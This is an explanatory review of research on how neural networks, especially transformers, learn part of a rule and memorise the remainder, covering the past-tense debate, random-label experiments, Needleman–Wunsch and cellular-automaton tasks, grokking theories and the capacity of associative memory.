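# How transformers memorise what a partly learned rule leaves over, and how to tell this from learning the algorithm

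## What does it mean to learn part of a rule and memorise the rest?

To train a neural network, a procedure compares the network's outputs on a set of examples with the correct ones and adjusts its weights (the numbers that govern its calculations) until the two match. Sometimes a single rule produces all the correct outputs, as in arithmetic or the spelling of regular verbs. A network that gets every training example right may then be computing the rule, or it may have stored the answers, or it may do some of each. In the last case, it has learned a partial rule, a regularity that gives the right output for some inputs or some parts of the output, and has fitted the other answers in some other way. Those other answers are the remainder. How a network fits them is an open question for transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

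Linguists and psychologists argued over one such case, the English past tense, for decades before transformers existed. In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland built a small network that turned verb stems into past tenses, and they took it as evidence against explicit rules in the mind. Pinker and Prince strongly disputed this in 1988, arguing that people form "jumped" from "jump" by a general rule but recall "went" from memory. The 1986 network performed poorly on verbs that were new to it. *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs* counts 37 wrong or ambiguous forms among 86 such verbs. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, showed that a modern network avoids most of the old criticisms, but they could not tell whether it handles regular and irregular verbs by one route or two, because its internal computations remained opaque. *Are we there yet?* (2019)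 replied that such networks still capture differences between individual verbs poorly. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, connect the debate to transformers, which generalise and memorise within one architecture.

The other origin is an experiment with pictures. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. An image network still learned to label 100% of its training pictures correctly, but it got only 9.78% right on held-out pictures, which were kept out of training. That is about what guessing gives. With the true labels and the same settings, it scored 100% in training and 85.75% on held-out pictures. When the researchers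 randomised only some of the labels, the networks fitted all of them, and held-out accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. The networks were evidently learning the pattern that remained and fitting the random labels as well. Researchers disagree about why networks that can memorise this much generalise at all. A popular answer is that they have a built-in preference for simple solutions, but Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that no theorem supports it.

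### How a transformer learns

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens. These are mostly words and pieces of words in a language model, but can be single letters and numbers in the small experiments relevant here. The model keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each position and updates these vectors layer by layer.

*From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes how attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. The fit between one token's query and another token's key sets a weight, and the head's output for a token is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. If nearly all the weight falls on one earlier token, the head in effect carries that token's content to the current position. A feed-forward layer then transforms the vector at each position separately. According to Barolo, the feed-forward layers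 hold about two thirds of a model's parameters.

After its last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training changes the weights to raise the probability of the correct one. Each change, computed from one batch of examples, is called an optimizer update.

During training, the model predicts each answer token from the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have written different ones, a method called teacher forcing. When it predicts the fifth token, for example, it is given the correct first four. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives the training objective for a problem p with answer tokens r₁, r₂ and so on as maximising the sum of log P(rᵢ | p, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁). In free generation, the earlier answer tokens are the model's own output.

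Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers to find a route on a map where several roads leave a central point and only one reaches the goal. Once the training data have supplied the first stop, each later stop follows from a single line of the map, so the model can fit those stops without planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a "Clever Hans cheat", after the horse that seemed to do sums but was reacting to its trainer. The model failed to learn which road to choose at the start, which does need planning. When such a model has to write a route unaided, it is likely to get the first stop wrong, and *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how further errors can follow from that one.

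### A table with a rule behind it

To study partial rules, it helps to have a task whose rule is fully known. So, Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, use the Needleman–Wunsch (NW) algorithm, a method from 1970 for scoring how well two strings of DNA letters line up. The model receives two strings and must write out the whole table of scores that the algorithm would produce. The border cells are 0, −5, −10 and so on, along the top and down the left side. Every interior cell follows from three neighbours:

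M(i,j) = max{ M(i−1,j−1) + s, M(i−1,j) − 5, M(i,j−1) − 5 }

Here s is 5 if the two letters for that cell match and −4 if they differ. The diagonal option pairs the two letters. The options from above and from the left each leave a gap in one of the strings, which subtracts 5 from the score.

For the strings AC and AG the table looks like this:

| | | A | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| | 0 | −5 | −10 |
| **A** | −5 | 5 | 0 |
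| **C** | −10 | 0 | 1 |

In the first interior cell, both letters are A. The diagonal neighbour is 0, so the diagonal option gives 0 + 5 = 5. Each gap option gives −5 − 5 = −10, so the maximum is 5. In the cell to its right, the letters are A and G. The diagonal option gives −5 − 4 = −9, the cell above gives −10 − 5 = −15, and the cell to the left gives 5 − 5 = 0, so the maximum is 0. The cell for C and A is also 0, this time from the 5 above it. In the last cell, the letters are C and G. The diagonal option gives 5 − 4 = 1 and both gap options give −5, so the best alignment, which pairs A with A and C with G, has a score of 1.

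A model that has learned only "diagonal neighbour plus match score" gets the 5 and the 1 right but writes −9 in place of each zero. A model that has learned only "larger neighbour above or to the left, minus 5" gets the two zeros right and the 5 and the 1 wrong. Every cell in the table follows one of these two regularities, but choosing the right one for each cell requires taking the maximum, which neither regularity includes.

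A partial rule can be correct for an entire input. For AC and GT, which share no letter, the interior cells are −4, −9, −9 and −8, and the diagonal rule produces all four. The same holds for any two strings of equal length that share no letter, because opening a gap never scores higher than pairing the letters. A researcher who tested only such strings would conclude that the model had learned the NW rule.

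### Why the score exaggerates small errors

The main experiments of So and colleagues use strings of five letters, so the table has 36 cells. Eleven are border cells that never change, and the other 25 depend on the strings. The main measure is exact-match accuracy, the share of examples in which every output token is correct, so one wrong cell makes the whole table count as wrong.

If errors in the 25 interior cells were independent, a model with 95% cell accuracy would get 0.95²⁵, or about 28%, of tables exactly right. At 99% cell accuracy, it would get about 78% right. The strict threshold used by So and colleagues is 98% exact match, which would require about 99.92% cell accuracy. A difference of a few cells in a thousand can therefore determine whether a model seems to have mastered the task.

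Real errors are not independent. A model that has learned only part of a rule tends to get the same kind of cell wrong, and in free generation one wrong cell can cause errors in the cells computed from it. At the same cell accuracy, clustered errors leave fewer tables with a mistake than scattered ones would, so 28% is a rough estimate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives a similar warning about long tasks in general, because compounding calculations assume a constant accuracy per step, while language models' accuracy varies and they sometimes correct themselves.

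All-or-nothing scores can also make gradual learning look sudden. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Schaeffer and colleagues' 2023 argument that, when an ability seems to appear suddenly as models grow, exact match jumps while the probability of the individual tokens changes smoothly. So a low exact-match score is weak evidence that a model lacks the rule, since it may have nearly all of it. A perfect score on the training tables is also weak evidence that the model has the rule, because it may have got the last cells right by other means.

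### What could supply the remaining answers

Suppose a model has so far learned only the diagonal rule. It still gets two cells wrong on AC and AG, and further updates will keep changing its weights until those are correct too. So and colleagues call this residual exact fitting, which means fitting the training predictions that the rule learned so far does not yet explain. The model can reach 100% training accuracy either by learning more of the rule, which here means the two gap options and the maximum, or by some form of memorisation.

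The kind of memory involved is much less clear. In the first version of their paper, So and colleagues suggest that residual fitting may be "local associative or copying-like", so it need not be a pure lookup table. Their evidence comes from training curves and from a probe that attaches random strings to the answers, and they leave the internal mechanism open. Still, their remark distinguishes between several things that are often all called "memorisation".

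The crudest form of memorisation is whole-example memorisation, in which the model stores an answer for one complete input. For AC with AG, for example, it stores 0 for the second interior cell. That entry doesn't help with AC and AT, even though the answer is the same.

Associative lookup needs only a cue, which may be a fragment of the input or of the output written so far. For example, a model could learn to write 0 whenever the cell to the left holds 5 and the two letters differ. This gives the correct second interior cell for AC and AG, and for many other pairs. It fails on ACG and ACT, where the last cell meets both conditions but should be 6 because its diagonal neighbour is 10. An association like this generalises a little, so on some held-out inputs it would look like knowledge of the rule.

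A copying-like head gets the missing value from the context by finding an earlier token and passing its value to the current prediction. In the table for AC and AG, a head that copied the first 0 across the diagonal would get the second 0 right without any arithmetic. This works whenever the two strings begin with the same letter. It fails for AC and GA, because one cell is 0 and its mirror image is −9. Teacher forcing favours copying, because the earlier cell is always correct during training.

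Alternatively, there may be no separate store. Training might slightly adjust the same calculation that gives the regular answers, so that the output changes from −9 to 0 for this pair of strings and perhaps for a few similar ones. A researcher looking for a stored entry would then find none.

These accounts are compatible. A model might copy some cells and look up others, and it might use different methods at different stages of training. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, survey what researchers have found inside language models and conclude that simple heuristics persist alongside more principled mechanisms. They reserve their highest grade of understanding for a model that has stopped relying on memorised facts and found a compact circuit that connects them. A circuit is the set of internal components that together carry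 out a particular computation. A model that has learned part of a rule and memorised the exceptions is partway to that grade and might never reach it.

### When a lookup table is an algorithm

Here, a learned algorithm means a computation that gives the right output for every input in a stated domain, including combinations absent from training. Any claim that a model has learned an algorithm has to specify the domain, because a list of stored answers would qualify if the domain contained only the training examples. A model trained on five-letter strings may get all of them right and still not qualify if the domain includes strings of every length.

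There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible pairs of five-letter strings over four letters. The largest training set that So and colleagues used for the task has 100,000 pairs, less than a tenth of the total. High accuracy on held-out pairs therefore can't come from memorising whole examples alone, but it could still come from a collection of associations that usually give the right answer, particularly if the model still gets a few kinds of input wrong.

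The philosopher Ned Block described a limiting case of memorisation in 1981. He imagined a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that stores a reply for every possible conversation up to some length. Its replies are faultless within that limit, but it only looks them up. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) calculates that the machine would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries for conversations of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Choi proposes that a system memorises if its description has to grow with the number of answers it can give, and knows the domain if a description of fixed size keeps covering more answers as the domain grows.

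The proposal captures what is wrong with Blockhead, but it is strict. An electronic adder built for numbers of a fixed width adds every such pair correctly, yet Choi denies that it knows addition, because a wider adder needs more hardware. Under the definition used here, the adder does implement an algorithm for numbers of that width. This looser standard suits the NW experiments better. The main ones use only five-letter strings, so we can't observe what happens as the inputs get longer.

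Lookup and algorithm are harder to tell apart when an algorithm can itself be carried out by lookup. In each step of the NW calculation, how much a cell differs from its diagonal neighbour depends on how much the cells above and to the left each differ from that neighbour, and on whether the letters match. With these scores, the differences for the cells above and to the left are always whole numbers from −5 to 10, so there are at most 16 × 16 × 2 = 512 cases, however long the strings. A model could store the result for every case and work through the table cell by cell, adding the stored result to the diagonal neighbour. It would never compare three options or take a maximum, but it would also never make a mistake, and by the definition above it would have learned an algorithm.

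An algorithm can itself contain stored entries. Choi's example, the procedure for adding with carries, relies on logical operations that amount to tables of four lines each. A lookup can also count as a rule, since Kirov and Cotterell note that looking up an irregular verb is the same as applying a rule whose context is that one verb. It is therefore more useful to ask how widely each stored entry applies, and whether the entries together cover the domain, than to ask whether a system contains any. An entry for a complete pair of five-letter strings applies to one input in a million, while the list of local steps applies to every input and is used 25 times per table.

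Models that have filled in only part of that list are hard to classify. Each entry they hold is both a stored answer and a piece of the rule that works for a great many inputs. Such a model would do well on most held-out tables and fail wherever a missing case came up. Whether we call it a partial rule or a good memory is partly a matter of wording, but a researcher could predict where it would fail and test the prediction.

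## Why does training stop at part of a rule and memorise the remainder?

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the network's predictions are from the correct answers, and gives no separate reward for finding a rule. Each optimizer update uses the gradient to change the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. An update can lower the loss by storing one answer or by moving the network towards the rule. Which happens first depends largely on how quickly the network can learn each way.

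### Shared patterns come first

If a thousand training examples follow the same regularity, every batch contains some of them. These examples change the weights in similar ways, so their effects add up. An arbitrary label affects the weights only when its own example comes up, and other arbitrary labels push the weights in unrelated directions. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* says that general solutions get "more frequent and more consistent gradient updates".

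*An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (2018) analyses how deep linear networks learn. Each layer in these networks only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. The paper splits the relation between inputs and outputs in the training data into modes. Each mode links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs, and its singular value measures the strength of the link. The network learns stronger modes earlier.

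A simple rule produces a few strong modes, while random labels with the same overall variance spread it over many weak ones. For example, a rule with a single mode of singular value 10 has a variance of 100, because variance is proportional to the square of the singular value. If random labels spread that variance evenly over 50 modes, each mode has a variance of 2 and a singular value of about 1.4. Learning time is roughly inversely proportional to the singular value, so the random labels would take about seven times as long to learn.

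A network learns a rule with several modes in stages. When the rule in the 2018 study had three modes, the error fell in separate steps as the network learned them. Between steps, the network had learned only part of the rule. After the last step, it began to fit the noise in the labels, and its training error kept falling while its error on new inputs rose. If a mode is weaker than a certain threshold, the noise leaves no usable trace of it in the training data, and the network can only memorise the answers that depend on it.

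Nonlinear networks in the same study learned in similar stages, though they began fitting noise earlier. But a linear network can't compute a maximum, which the Needleman–Wunsch (NW) table requires, so we can't use its modes to tell which parts of such a rule are easy to learn.

### Signals that need only a few inputs

In the second version of their paper, So and colleagues propose a measure for nonlinear rules and test it on elementary cellular automata. In these, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, is updated step by step. A cell's new value depends on the previous values of that cell and its left and right neighbours, which are called its parents. The model receives a row of 20 cells, with the two ends joined, and has to write the next eight rows. The researchers kept the model, output length and training settings the same for every rule, so differences in learning had to come from the rules.

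They compared three, known by their standard numbers:

- Rule 90 gives 1 if the left and right parents differ.
- Rule 150 gives 1 if an odd number of the three parents are 1.
- Rule 110 gives 1 if the middle or right parent is 1, except when all three are 1.

The measure is the k-order signal, G_k. It is the largest reduction in uncertainty about a cell that an ideal predictor could achieve by looking at no more than k parents:

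G_k(P) = log₂|Y| − min H_P(Y | X_U)

Y is the cell's new value and |Y| is the number of possible values. With two values, log₂|Y| is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. P is the distribution of the previous row. H_P(Y | X_U) is the uncertainty that remains once the predictor knows the parents in the set U, and the minimum is over all sets of at most k parents. G_0 therefore measures what the predictor gains from the frequencies of 0 and 1 alone. Signals that need few or no parents are called lower-order signals. When all rows are equally likely, the values are:

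| Signal, in bits | Rule 90 | Rule 150 | Rule 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G_0 (no parents) | 0 | 0 | 0.046 |
| G_1 (at most one parent) | 0 | 0 | 0.094 |
| G_2 (at most two parents) | 1 | 0 | 0.750 |
| G_3 (all three parents) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under Rule 110, five of the eight combinations of parents give 1, so always guessing 1 is better than tossing a coin. Knowing one parent helps a little more. A predictor that knows the middle and right parents can write 1 if either is 1 and 0 otherwise, which is correct for seven of the eight combinations. This is a partial rule, and its remainder is the cells whose parents are all 1.

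Rule 90 has no such partial solution. Knowing only the left or only the right parent leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the two together determine it. In Rule 150, the output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 when two of the three parents are known.

The model learned Rule 110 most easily. As the dataset grew, it needed fewer updates to get held-out rows right, until the number levelled off. On Rule 150, it fitted small training sets but rarely got held-out rows right, and with larger sets training ended before it had fitted even the training rows. Rule 90 fell in between. With small datasets, training accuracy rose long before held-out accuracy, while with large ones the two rose together, but more slowly as the dataset grew.

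Rule 110 was easier to learn than Rule 90, even though two parents determine Rule 90 completely and Rule 110 only partly. A small gain from one parent, or from none, seems to help more than a large gain that requires combining two. So and colleagues relate this to theoretical work on "staircase" functions, which networks learn by building complex features on simpler ones. However, three rules are weak evidence for a general pattern, and these three also differ in other ways.

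A better test is to add lower-order signals to a rule that lacks them. In an experiment by So and colleagues, models were trained on Rule 90 using only starting rows with 13, 14 or 15 ones. About two thirds of the cells in such rows are 1. If the left parent is 1, the right one probably is too, so the output is probably 0. One parent alone now helps predict the output, although the rule is the same. With larger datasets, models trained on these rows needed substantially fewer updates to reach 98% accuracy on ordinary held-out rows. The restriction changes several properties of the inputs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of any one G_k.

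Lower-order signals can also arise by chance. In a small random sample, some cells will be 1 slightly too often, or will happen to agree with the output. These chance signals shrink as the sample grows, which might help explain why more data can slow learning, as So and colleagues had found in the NW task. To test this, they built two datasets of 2,000 rows, Random and Balanced, with different starting rows but identical outputs for the model to write. This was possible because, under Rule 90, every row that can occur as an output has exactly four possible predecessors. In the Balanced set, they paired each starting row with its opposite, in which every 0 becomes 1 and every 1 becomes 0. This makes G_1 exactly zero at the first step. In the Random set, they picked two of the four predecessors at random, which leaves a small chance signal.

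Over nine runs on each set, models took longer on average to reach 98% training accuracy on the Balanced set than on the Random set. This fits the theory, but balancing changed more than G_1. So and colleagues point out that it also changed how often each input cell is 1 and how much inputs with the same output differ. Two such inputs always differ in all 20 cells in the Balanced set, whereas about two thirds of the pairs in the Random set differ in only 10. That difference alone might make the Random set easier for a model that memorises by similarity. Training accuracy also can't show whether a model learned the rule faster or just memorised faster.

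The chance signals are also tiny. In a random sample of 2,000 rows, the accidental dependence between a given parent and the output is about 0.0004 bits by the usual approximation, 1/(2N ln 2), compared with 0.094 bits for Rule 110. In a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, which So and colleagues also cite, smaller datasets still sped up learning parity after the researchers removed biases of this kind. The experiment with 13 to 15 ones is therefore the stronger evidence that lower-order signals matter.

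Nobody has measured such signals in the NW task, but some candidates are obvious. For example, the first interior cell is 5 if the first letters match and −4 if they don't. With random letters, a model that always writes −4 there is right three times in four.

### A race between the rule and memory

A model that has learned the easy part of a rule most likely stops there because it memorises the remaining examples first, which removes the pressure to learn the rest. With the loss that language models normally use, the gradient on the correct token's score has size 1 minus the probability the model gives that token. At a probability of 0.25 the gradient is 0.75, and at 0.99 it is 0.01, so an example that the model has memorised contributes almost nothing to further learning of the rule. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) bases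 a theory on this interaction. The theory assumes that a network has separate parts for memorising and generalising, and that each part's learning rate depends on how much the other has already reduced the loss. In the simple one-layer model that the study analyses, the relative speeds of the two parts determine whether the network memorises or generalises.

Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) measured both speeds in *The two clocks and the innovation window*. Their task was to generate black-and-white images of 36 pixels, divided into groups that must each contain an even number of black pixels, a rule called even parity. In a group of six, the model can predict a pixel only by combining all five others, because any four or fewer give no information about it. In the terms of So and colleagues, parity has no lower-order signal. Larger groups therefore make the rule harder to learn without making it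 longer to state.

The main results are for diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Wang and colleagues counted the rule as learned once more than 90% of generated images obeyed it, and memorisation as begun once more than 10% were exact copies of training images. The time to learn the rule rose about tenfold with each pixel added to the group, from roughly 10³ training steps for groups of 2 to 10⁴ for groups of 3 and 10⁵ for groups of 4. It hardly depended on the size of the dataset.

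The time to memorise hardly depended on the rule, but it did depend on N, the number of training images. It was about 35·N^1.14 steps. For N = 4,096 this gives:

4,096^1.14 ≈ 13,100 and 35 × 13,100 ≈ 460,000 steps

With 256 images in each batch, the model has by then trained on every image nearly 29,000 times. It learns the rule for groups of 4 in about 100,000 steps, so for about the next 360,000 steps it produces images that obey the rule and are not copies of training images. Wang and colleagues call this period the innovation window. Doubling the dataset multiplies the memorisation time by about 2.2, which lengthens the window.

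For groups of 6, the outcome depended on the number of training images. With 1,024 or 2,048, the models failed to learn the rule because they memorised the images first, but they did learn it with about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000. If the steps needed to learn the rule rose exactly tenfold with each extra pixel, groups of 6 would have taken 10⁷ steps, ten times longer than the runs lasted, so the tenfold figure is only a rough guide. No model learned groups of 9 or more. Larger models learned the rule sooner, but they also memorised sooner, so extra size didn't reliably help them learn the rule before they memorised the images.

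Wang and colleagues also found that most of the valid groups in the new images had appeared in the training data, and they conclude that the models were mainly recombining memorised groups. For small groups, this finding can't distinguish memorisation from knowledge of the rule. There are only 32 valid groups of six pixels, and 4,096 training images contain 24,576 groups, so a model that knew the rule perfectly would also produce only groups it had seen in training. Even for groups of 12, the training images contain 12,288 groups, enough to cover nearly all of the 2,048 valid patterns. A model that stored a list of the 32 valid groups would also meet this report's definition of a learned algorithm.

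Their GPT runs are more relevant to partial rules in language models, because a GPT-style transformer generates the image one pixel at a time, as a language model generates text. It too learned the rule first and memorised later, for groups of up to 6, but did both faster. Memorisation took about 2.1·N^0.97 steps for N images, or 6,700 steps for 4,096 images, which left a much shorter window between learning the rule and memorising. Once memorisation had begun, it was complete within a few thousand steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the GPT model is trained on the same opening pixels repeatedly, while a diffusion model gets new noise every time.

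In the GPT runs with groups of 6, the effect of the rule appeared at the last pixel of each group, which the other five determine. Memorisation appeared at every pixel after about the eleventh. Ten of the first eleven pixels are free to vary, which allows 1,024 different openings, so each opening fits only about four of the 4,096 training images. By that point, the model could use the opening to recall the rest of the image.

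Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, made a similar comparison using small transformers and modular division, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. They measured how long a model took to generalise on this task and how long a model of the same size took to memorise an equally large set of random answers. Memorising took about 12·exp(11.1·f) passes through the data, where f is the share of the model's storage capacity that the answers would fill. That is about 37 passes at f = 0.1 and 3,100 at f = 0.5. Larger models memorise faster because the same answers fill a smaller share of their capacity. Smaller models often generalised immediately, even when they had room to memorise everything, because the rule was quicker to learn. The two times were equal at a model size close to the one where models began to memorise first, though with a consistent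 offset.

These studies consider whether a model first learns a complete rule or memorises the whole training set. A partial rule leaves fewer answers to memorise, so the model may fit the training set sooner and have less time to learn the rest of the rule. This is an inference from the results, and neither study tested it.

### How one model can hold both

Once a model has memorised some answers, they might be expected to spoil the rule. The Rules-and-Facts model of Farné and colleagues shows mathematically when they do. Each input x is a list of d random numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label is +1 or −1 according to a rule:

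y = sign(w*·x / √d)

The rule adds up the numbers in x, using fixed weights w*, and takes the sign of the total. With probability ε, the label is instead set by a coin toss, and Farné and colleagues call such a label a fact. The learner is given all the labels but not told which are facts. The researchers measure the memorisation error, which is the share of facts the trained model gets wrong, and the generalisation error, which is the share of new inputs on which the model departs from the rule.

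A linear model can't keep its error low on both the facts and new inputs, because its one set of weights can only split the inputs with a flat boundary. If the boundary is in the right place for the rule, the model gets half of the facts wrong, since their labels were set by coin tosses that have nothing to do with the rule. Tilting the boundary to fit more facts makes the model get more new inputs wrong.

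Kernel methods can do better. They classify an input by comparing it with every training example, using a function of their similarity ρ. In the limit of very long inputs, only two properties of this function matter, and a simple function that has both is:

K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ_*²ρ²

For two different random inputs of 10,000 numbers, ρ is typically about 0.01 in size, so ρ² is about 0.0001. The μ_* term is then negligible, and μ₁ controls how much each example affects the predictions for others, which is how the model learns the rule. When an input repeats a training example, ρ is 1 and both terms count in full. The μ_* term can therefore store a fact about one example while barely affecting the predictions for other inputs.

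Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, controls the balance between the two errors. With almost no penalty, any kernel with a positive μ_* fits every fact. A stronger penalty makes the model forget facts but can, up to a point, reduce its error on the rule. The possible reduction depends on the ratio of μ₁ to μ_*.

Farné and colleagues give figures for ε = 0.1 and two rule-following examples per dimension. An ideal learner, which knows how the data were generated but not the rule's weights, has a generalisation error of 0.2008 because it has so few examples. With the square loss, the squared difference between prediction and label, the lowest achievable error is 0.2084. The linear model can reach this error, but according to the theory's equations, it then gets about 24% of the facts wrong. A kernel with μ₁ about 1.03 times μ_* reaches it with practically no penalty, and so recalls every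 fact. If μ₁ is larger relative to μ_*, the model has to forget some facts to reach the same error, and if it is smaller, the model recalls all the facts but learns the rule less well.

The gap between 0.2008 and 0.2084 is small, but it would grow relative to the errors as the data increased. With a hundred times as much data, the ideal learner's error would fall about a hundredfold and the kernel's only about tenfold.

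The kernel's features are fixed in advance, whereas a neural network learns its own. Farné and colleagues therefore trained image networks to tell cats from dogs, and mixed in 1,228 pictures of cars with random labels. They then froze each network's features and refitted only its output layer with different penalties. With untrained features, the penalty that worked best for cats and dogs lost many of the car labels, but with features from a four-layer network, the best penalty kept them all. This shows that training can produce features that support both learning the rule and memorising the exceptions, but it doesn't explain how. The researchers leave open whether memorisation in a transformer would be concentrated in particular parts, such as the attention heads or the feed-forward layers.

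The theory also assumes an infinitely wide model, so capacity never runs out. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies models that can retain only a limited amount of information. Storing the rule, the facts or a record of which examples appeared in training then leaves less capacity for the other two. This is consistent with Farné and colleagues, because rules and facts can coexist without competing in a model large enough to hold both.

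### Does memory cost more as the data grow?

An earlier theory held that the network would eventually favour the rule over memorisation. It was meant to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data and then, after much more training, suddenly starts getting held-out inputs right. In 2023, Varma, Shah and colleagues argued in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that the network contains a memorising circuit, which forms quickly, and a generalising circuit, which forms slowly but is more efficient, meaning that it produces strong outputs from smaller weights. Weight decay, a common training setting, constantly shrinks the overall size of the weights, called the weight norm. Under that pressure, the network gradually replaces the memorising circuit with the generalising one.

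The central claim is that dataset size determines which circuit needs the smaller weight norm. The memorising circuit must store each additional example, so its norm has to grow for it to answer with the same confidence. The generalising circuit already gives the right answer for the new example and doesn't have to change. The generalising circuit should therefore need the smaller norm above some critical dataset size, and the memorising circuit below it.

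Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers that added numbers with wrap-around at 113. When they trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, the weight norm required for a given strength of output did rise with the number of examples. It stayed flat for networks that had learned the rule. The theory also predicted that a network which had already generalised would go back to memorising if training continued on a small enough part of the data. This happened, and the change was abrupt. The researchers also trained networks on amounts of data near the critical size, looking for ones that would settle on a mixture of the two circuits. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did, and one levelled off at 83% accuracy on held-out inputs.

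Later work supports parts of this account. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked 14 runs with a clear delay between memorising and generalising, and in all of them the weight norm was lower when the network generalised than when it memorised. How fast the norm fell predicted the length of the delay, but its value at memorisation did not. This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, because a network that has found the rule can fit the data with smaller weights.

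In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) rescaled the weights after every update to hold their norm at a chosen level. Networks generalised at levels both above and below the usual one, so no particular norm was necessary. But the delay before generalising grew exponentially with the norm. In their main experiments, raising the norm by 10% of its usual value about doubled the delay. The effect changed in networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers so that larger weights no longer mean stronger outputs. Most transformers use some form of layer normalisation, so this result may not carry over to them directly.

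Other studies dispute that a falling norm is needed. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) recounts an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which a network learned modular addition without weight decay while its norm was rising. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, saw the same in transformers, although these were trained partly on the outputs of another network that already knew a related rule. With neither that help nor weight decay, their networks did not generalise within 15,000 iterations. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) argues that the ratio of update size to weight size is what matters, and that weight decay works by increasing it. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reviews evidence that other measures, such as how few of a network's units are active, follow generalisation more closely than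 the norm.

Most of these objections concern what makes a network switch from memorising to using the rule. They don't challenge the finding that storing more random labels took a larger weight norm, while applying a rule to more examples did not. Varma and colleagues themselves called grokking without weight decay the biggest limitation of their theory, and suggested that some other pressure in training might favour efficient circuits in the same way. Weight norm now seems to be one of several influences on when the switch happens.

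Another limitation matters more for partial rules. Varma and colleagues say their explanation relies on there being no circuits between the memorising and generalising ones. A model that knows only the diagonal part of the NW rule, or seven of the eight cases of Rule 110, is in between. Its partial rule might need small enough weights to survive weight decay indefinitely, with a little memorisation to cover the exceptions. The theory allows this but doesn't predict it.

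### From the cost of memory to its mechanism

These theories explain why a remainder can exist and why a model might memorise it. They explain much less about how a transformer would do so, because most of them assume a particular form of memory. To show that their account was possible, Varma and colleagues simulated both circuits as ready-made lookup tables and let training adjust only the strength of each. In the Rules-and-Facts model, memory is a strong response to an input that closely resembles a stored one. Wang and colleagues counted copies of whole training images and of single groups, but such counts can't show how a model stores or retrieves what it copies.

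Another difficulty is that estimates based on random labels may exaggerate how much capacity a model needs to learn part of a rule and memorise the remainder. Song and Ye, Varma and colleagues, and Farné and colleagues all use random labels to represent what a model has to memorise, and a random label has no relation to anything else in the data. The remainder in a rule-governed task still follows from the rule, so a transformer could fit many of its answers by association or copying, with far less capacity than it would need for the same number of random labels.

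## How could lookup or copying supply the missing answers?

Associative lookup and copying are two easier ways to supply the answers that a partly learned rule misses than learning the full rule. Lookup recalls an answer from the weights, while copying takes it from tokens already in the context.

### Storing pairs in a matrix

The simplest associative memory is a single matrix. Suppose that each cue is a vector k and each output a vector v, all of length 1. Multiplying every number in v by every number in k gives a grid of products, written v kᵀ, which stores one pair. To store N pairs, we add up their grids:

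W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_N k_Nᵀ

Multiplying W by one of the cues, k_j, recalls its output:

W k_j = v_j + Σ v_i (k_i · k_j), summed over all i other than j

The first term is the output we want. The sum is interference from the other stored outputs, each weighted by the overlap between its cue and k_j. Cues at right angles to each other don't overlap, but a d-dimensional space has room for only d of them.

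The six-layer Needleman–Wunsch (NW) model of So and colleagues uses vectors of 384 numbers. Two random cues of that size typically overlap by 1/√384, or about 0.05, and the overlap is as often negative as positive. If the outputs are also random and each has a length of 1, the interference with N stored pairs has a length of about √(N/384), which is 0.5 for 100 pairs and 5 for 10,000.

The model can tolerate some interference because it doesn't have to reproduce v_j exactly. It only has to pick a token, so it compares the result with a vector for each possible token and takes the highest score. The correct token scores about 1. The interference points in a random direction, so only a small part of it affects the score of any one wrong token. With 1,000 pairs, the interference has a length of 1.6, but a typical wrong token scores less than 0.1 and the highest-scoring of a thousand only about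 0.3. With 10,000 pairs, a typical wrong token scores 5/√384, or about 0.26, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 scores about 1, so the memory starts to make mistakes.

*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how many cue-output pairs a matrix can store. If n random cues each have their own random output, some d × d matrix can give every correct output the top score when d² is above about 2·n·ln n, but none can when d² is below that. For 384 dimensions, the limit is about 8,200 pairs. The formula is exact only for very large memories, and a correction conjectured in the paper would raise the figure to about 12,000. The paper also proves that the plain sum of grids, which is less efficient, works when d² is above 8·n·ln n, which allows about 2,400 pairs.

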